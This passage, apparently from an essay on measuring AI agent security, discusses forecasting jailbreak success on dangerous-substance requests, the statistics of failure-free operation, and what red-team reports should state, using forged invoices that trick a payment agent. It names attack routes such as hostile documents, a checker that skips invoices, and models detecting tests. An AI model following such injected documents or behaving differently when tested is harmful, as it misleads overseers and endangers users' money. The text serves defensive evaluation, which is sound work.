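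Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, which is impressive for an event nobody had yet observed. But for a company, a tenfold error in the failure rate could mean a system that fails every 10 days on average instead of every 100. The forecasts depend on only the ten riskiest of the 900 queries, so a few unlucky draws can make them inaccurate.

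They also found that the total risk can be high even when no single query is very dangerous. If each of 10,000 queries has a 0.05% chance of working, at least one will almost certainly work.

The experiments tested the method only on larger sets up to 1,000 times the size of the smaller ones, and both came from the same source. The simulated attackers didn't learn from their failures. The experiments also covered only single models, so they don't show whether the pattern holds for a team of agents whose checks may fail together.

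For many companies, the harder problem is knowing whether next year's attacks will resemble the ones in the test, which no formula for extrapolating to larger samples can determine. The number of attacks is a smaller problem. At 0.2 attacks a day, the payment system faces 73 a year, and a tester could run more than that in a morning. Even at 20 a day, it faces 7,300 a year, only about seven times as many as in a test of 1,000.

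### What a clean record is worth

A company might try to avoid these problems by running the real system for a while and waiting to see whether it fails. Littlewood and Strigini worked out how much it could learn that way. They assume a constant hazard and an observer who starts with no useful opinion about its size. After a time *t*₀ without a failure, the chance of surviving a further time *t* is

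*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

A system that has run for 90 days without a failure therefore has a 50% chance of surviving another 90 days and about a 20% chance of surviving another year. The company would need 19 years without a failure to be 95% confident of one more. Applying the rule of three to a count of attempts gives a similarly modest result.

They were concerned with systems such as flight controls, which were usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. They note that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. Establishing a median time to failure of a billion hours by observation alone would take a billion hours without a failure.

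Other evidence can help, but only to a limited extent. If a developer's last nine systems all met their target, and nothing else is known, the same kind of calculation gives the tenth a 91% chance of doing so. The calculation assumes the tenth system is similar to the others, and there is no agreed way to measure similarity between pieces of software. Backup components help less than their separate failure rates suggest, because an input that makes one version of a program fail is often hard for the others too. A mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may differ from the real ones.

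A security tester has an advantage over an aircraft engineer, because a laboratory can run many years' worth of attacks in a day. At 73 attacks a year, 19 years' worth is about 1,400. But the test is useful only if those attacks are a fair sample of the ones the system will meet, and Littlewood and Strigini were pessimistic about applying results from one setting to another. They observed that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to describe the "stress" of a software environment well enough to convert between the two. The exposure formula partly provides that conversion for systems under attack, but it doesn't account for an attacker who reads about the company's new payment software and designs an attack for it.

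### The case for using the numbers anyway

A broader objection is that the numbers may not represent real security at all. Vilhelm Verendel's *Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis* (2009) surveyed attempts to measure security between 1981 and 2008, many of which borrowed methods from reliability theory and economics. Verendel found the validity of most of them "strikingly unclear", with little evidence that they described security in operation. The survey is too old to cover tests of AI agents, but most of those tests also don't compare the laboratory rate with what later happened to a deployed system.

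The security writer Adam Shostack replied in *Is Quantified Security a Weak Hypothesis?* (Shostack + Friends) that the standard was too broad. Nobody can represent a person's health correctly with numbers, he wrote, but many aspects of it are worth measuring. A measure can be useful without being entirely correct.

If one filter lets through 5% of attacks and another 1%, and real use multiplies both rates by the same unknown factor, the mean time to failure will be five times as long with the second filter. A company can therefore choose between them without knowing its exposure to attacks.

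The ranking can still reverse if the mix of attacks changes. Suppose system A fails against 1% of crude attacks and 10% of skilled ones, while system B fails against 2% and 4%. In a test with equal numbers of both, A fails 5.5% of the time and B 3%, so B looks safer. But if 99% of real attacks are crude, A fails about 1.1% of the time and B about 2%, so A is safer in deployment. A comparison is therefore much more trustworthy when one system does better against every kind of attack, and testers should publish results for each kind so that readers can check whether it does.

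Weaknesses found in laboratory tests also carry over well to deployed systems. If a test shows that the checker approves payments without opening the original invoice, a company with the same checker has the same weakness, whether it faces one attack a year or 100 a day. More frequent attacks only make the fix more urgent.

### What a report must state

Anyone else who wants to use a failure rate needs to know enough about the test to make these adjustments. The table lists the minimum information.

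| What to state | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|
| The event that counts as a failure, and how often it occurs without an attack | Leave out harmless errors and ordinary mistakes |
| The number of failures and the number of attempts, tasks and systems | Choose the right denominator and calculate the uncertainty |
| The attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget, and whether the attacker could adapt | Judge whether the rate fits background attacks, targeted ones or neither |
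| Where the attacks came from, including any that the testers discarded, with results for each kind | Reweight the rate for a different mixture of attacks |
| The models, prompts, tools, permissions and topology, with dates | Tell whether the rate still applies after an upgrade |
| Which filters, monitors and human approvals were active | Avoid counting a safeguard twice or assuming one that was missing |
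| How long each trial lasted and whether memory carried over | Convert attempts into time and judge the risk of longer operation |
| How often the model could tell that it was in a test, compared with real records | Estimate the likely direction of the bias |

A usable result for the payment system might be that, in May 2026, forged invoices moved money in 50 of 1,000 attempts, with ten attempts on each of 100 tasks and at least one success on 15 of them. The attacker could see only whether the money arrived. The checker was active, no person approved the payments, and the testers cleared the agents' memory after each attempt. To work out whether this 5% rate means a failure every 100 days or every day, a company would still have to count the hostile documents it receives.
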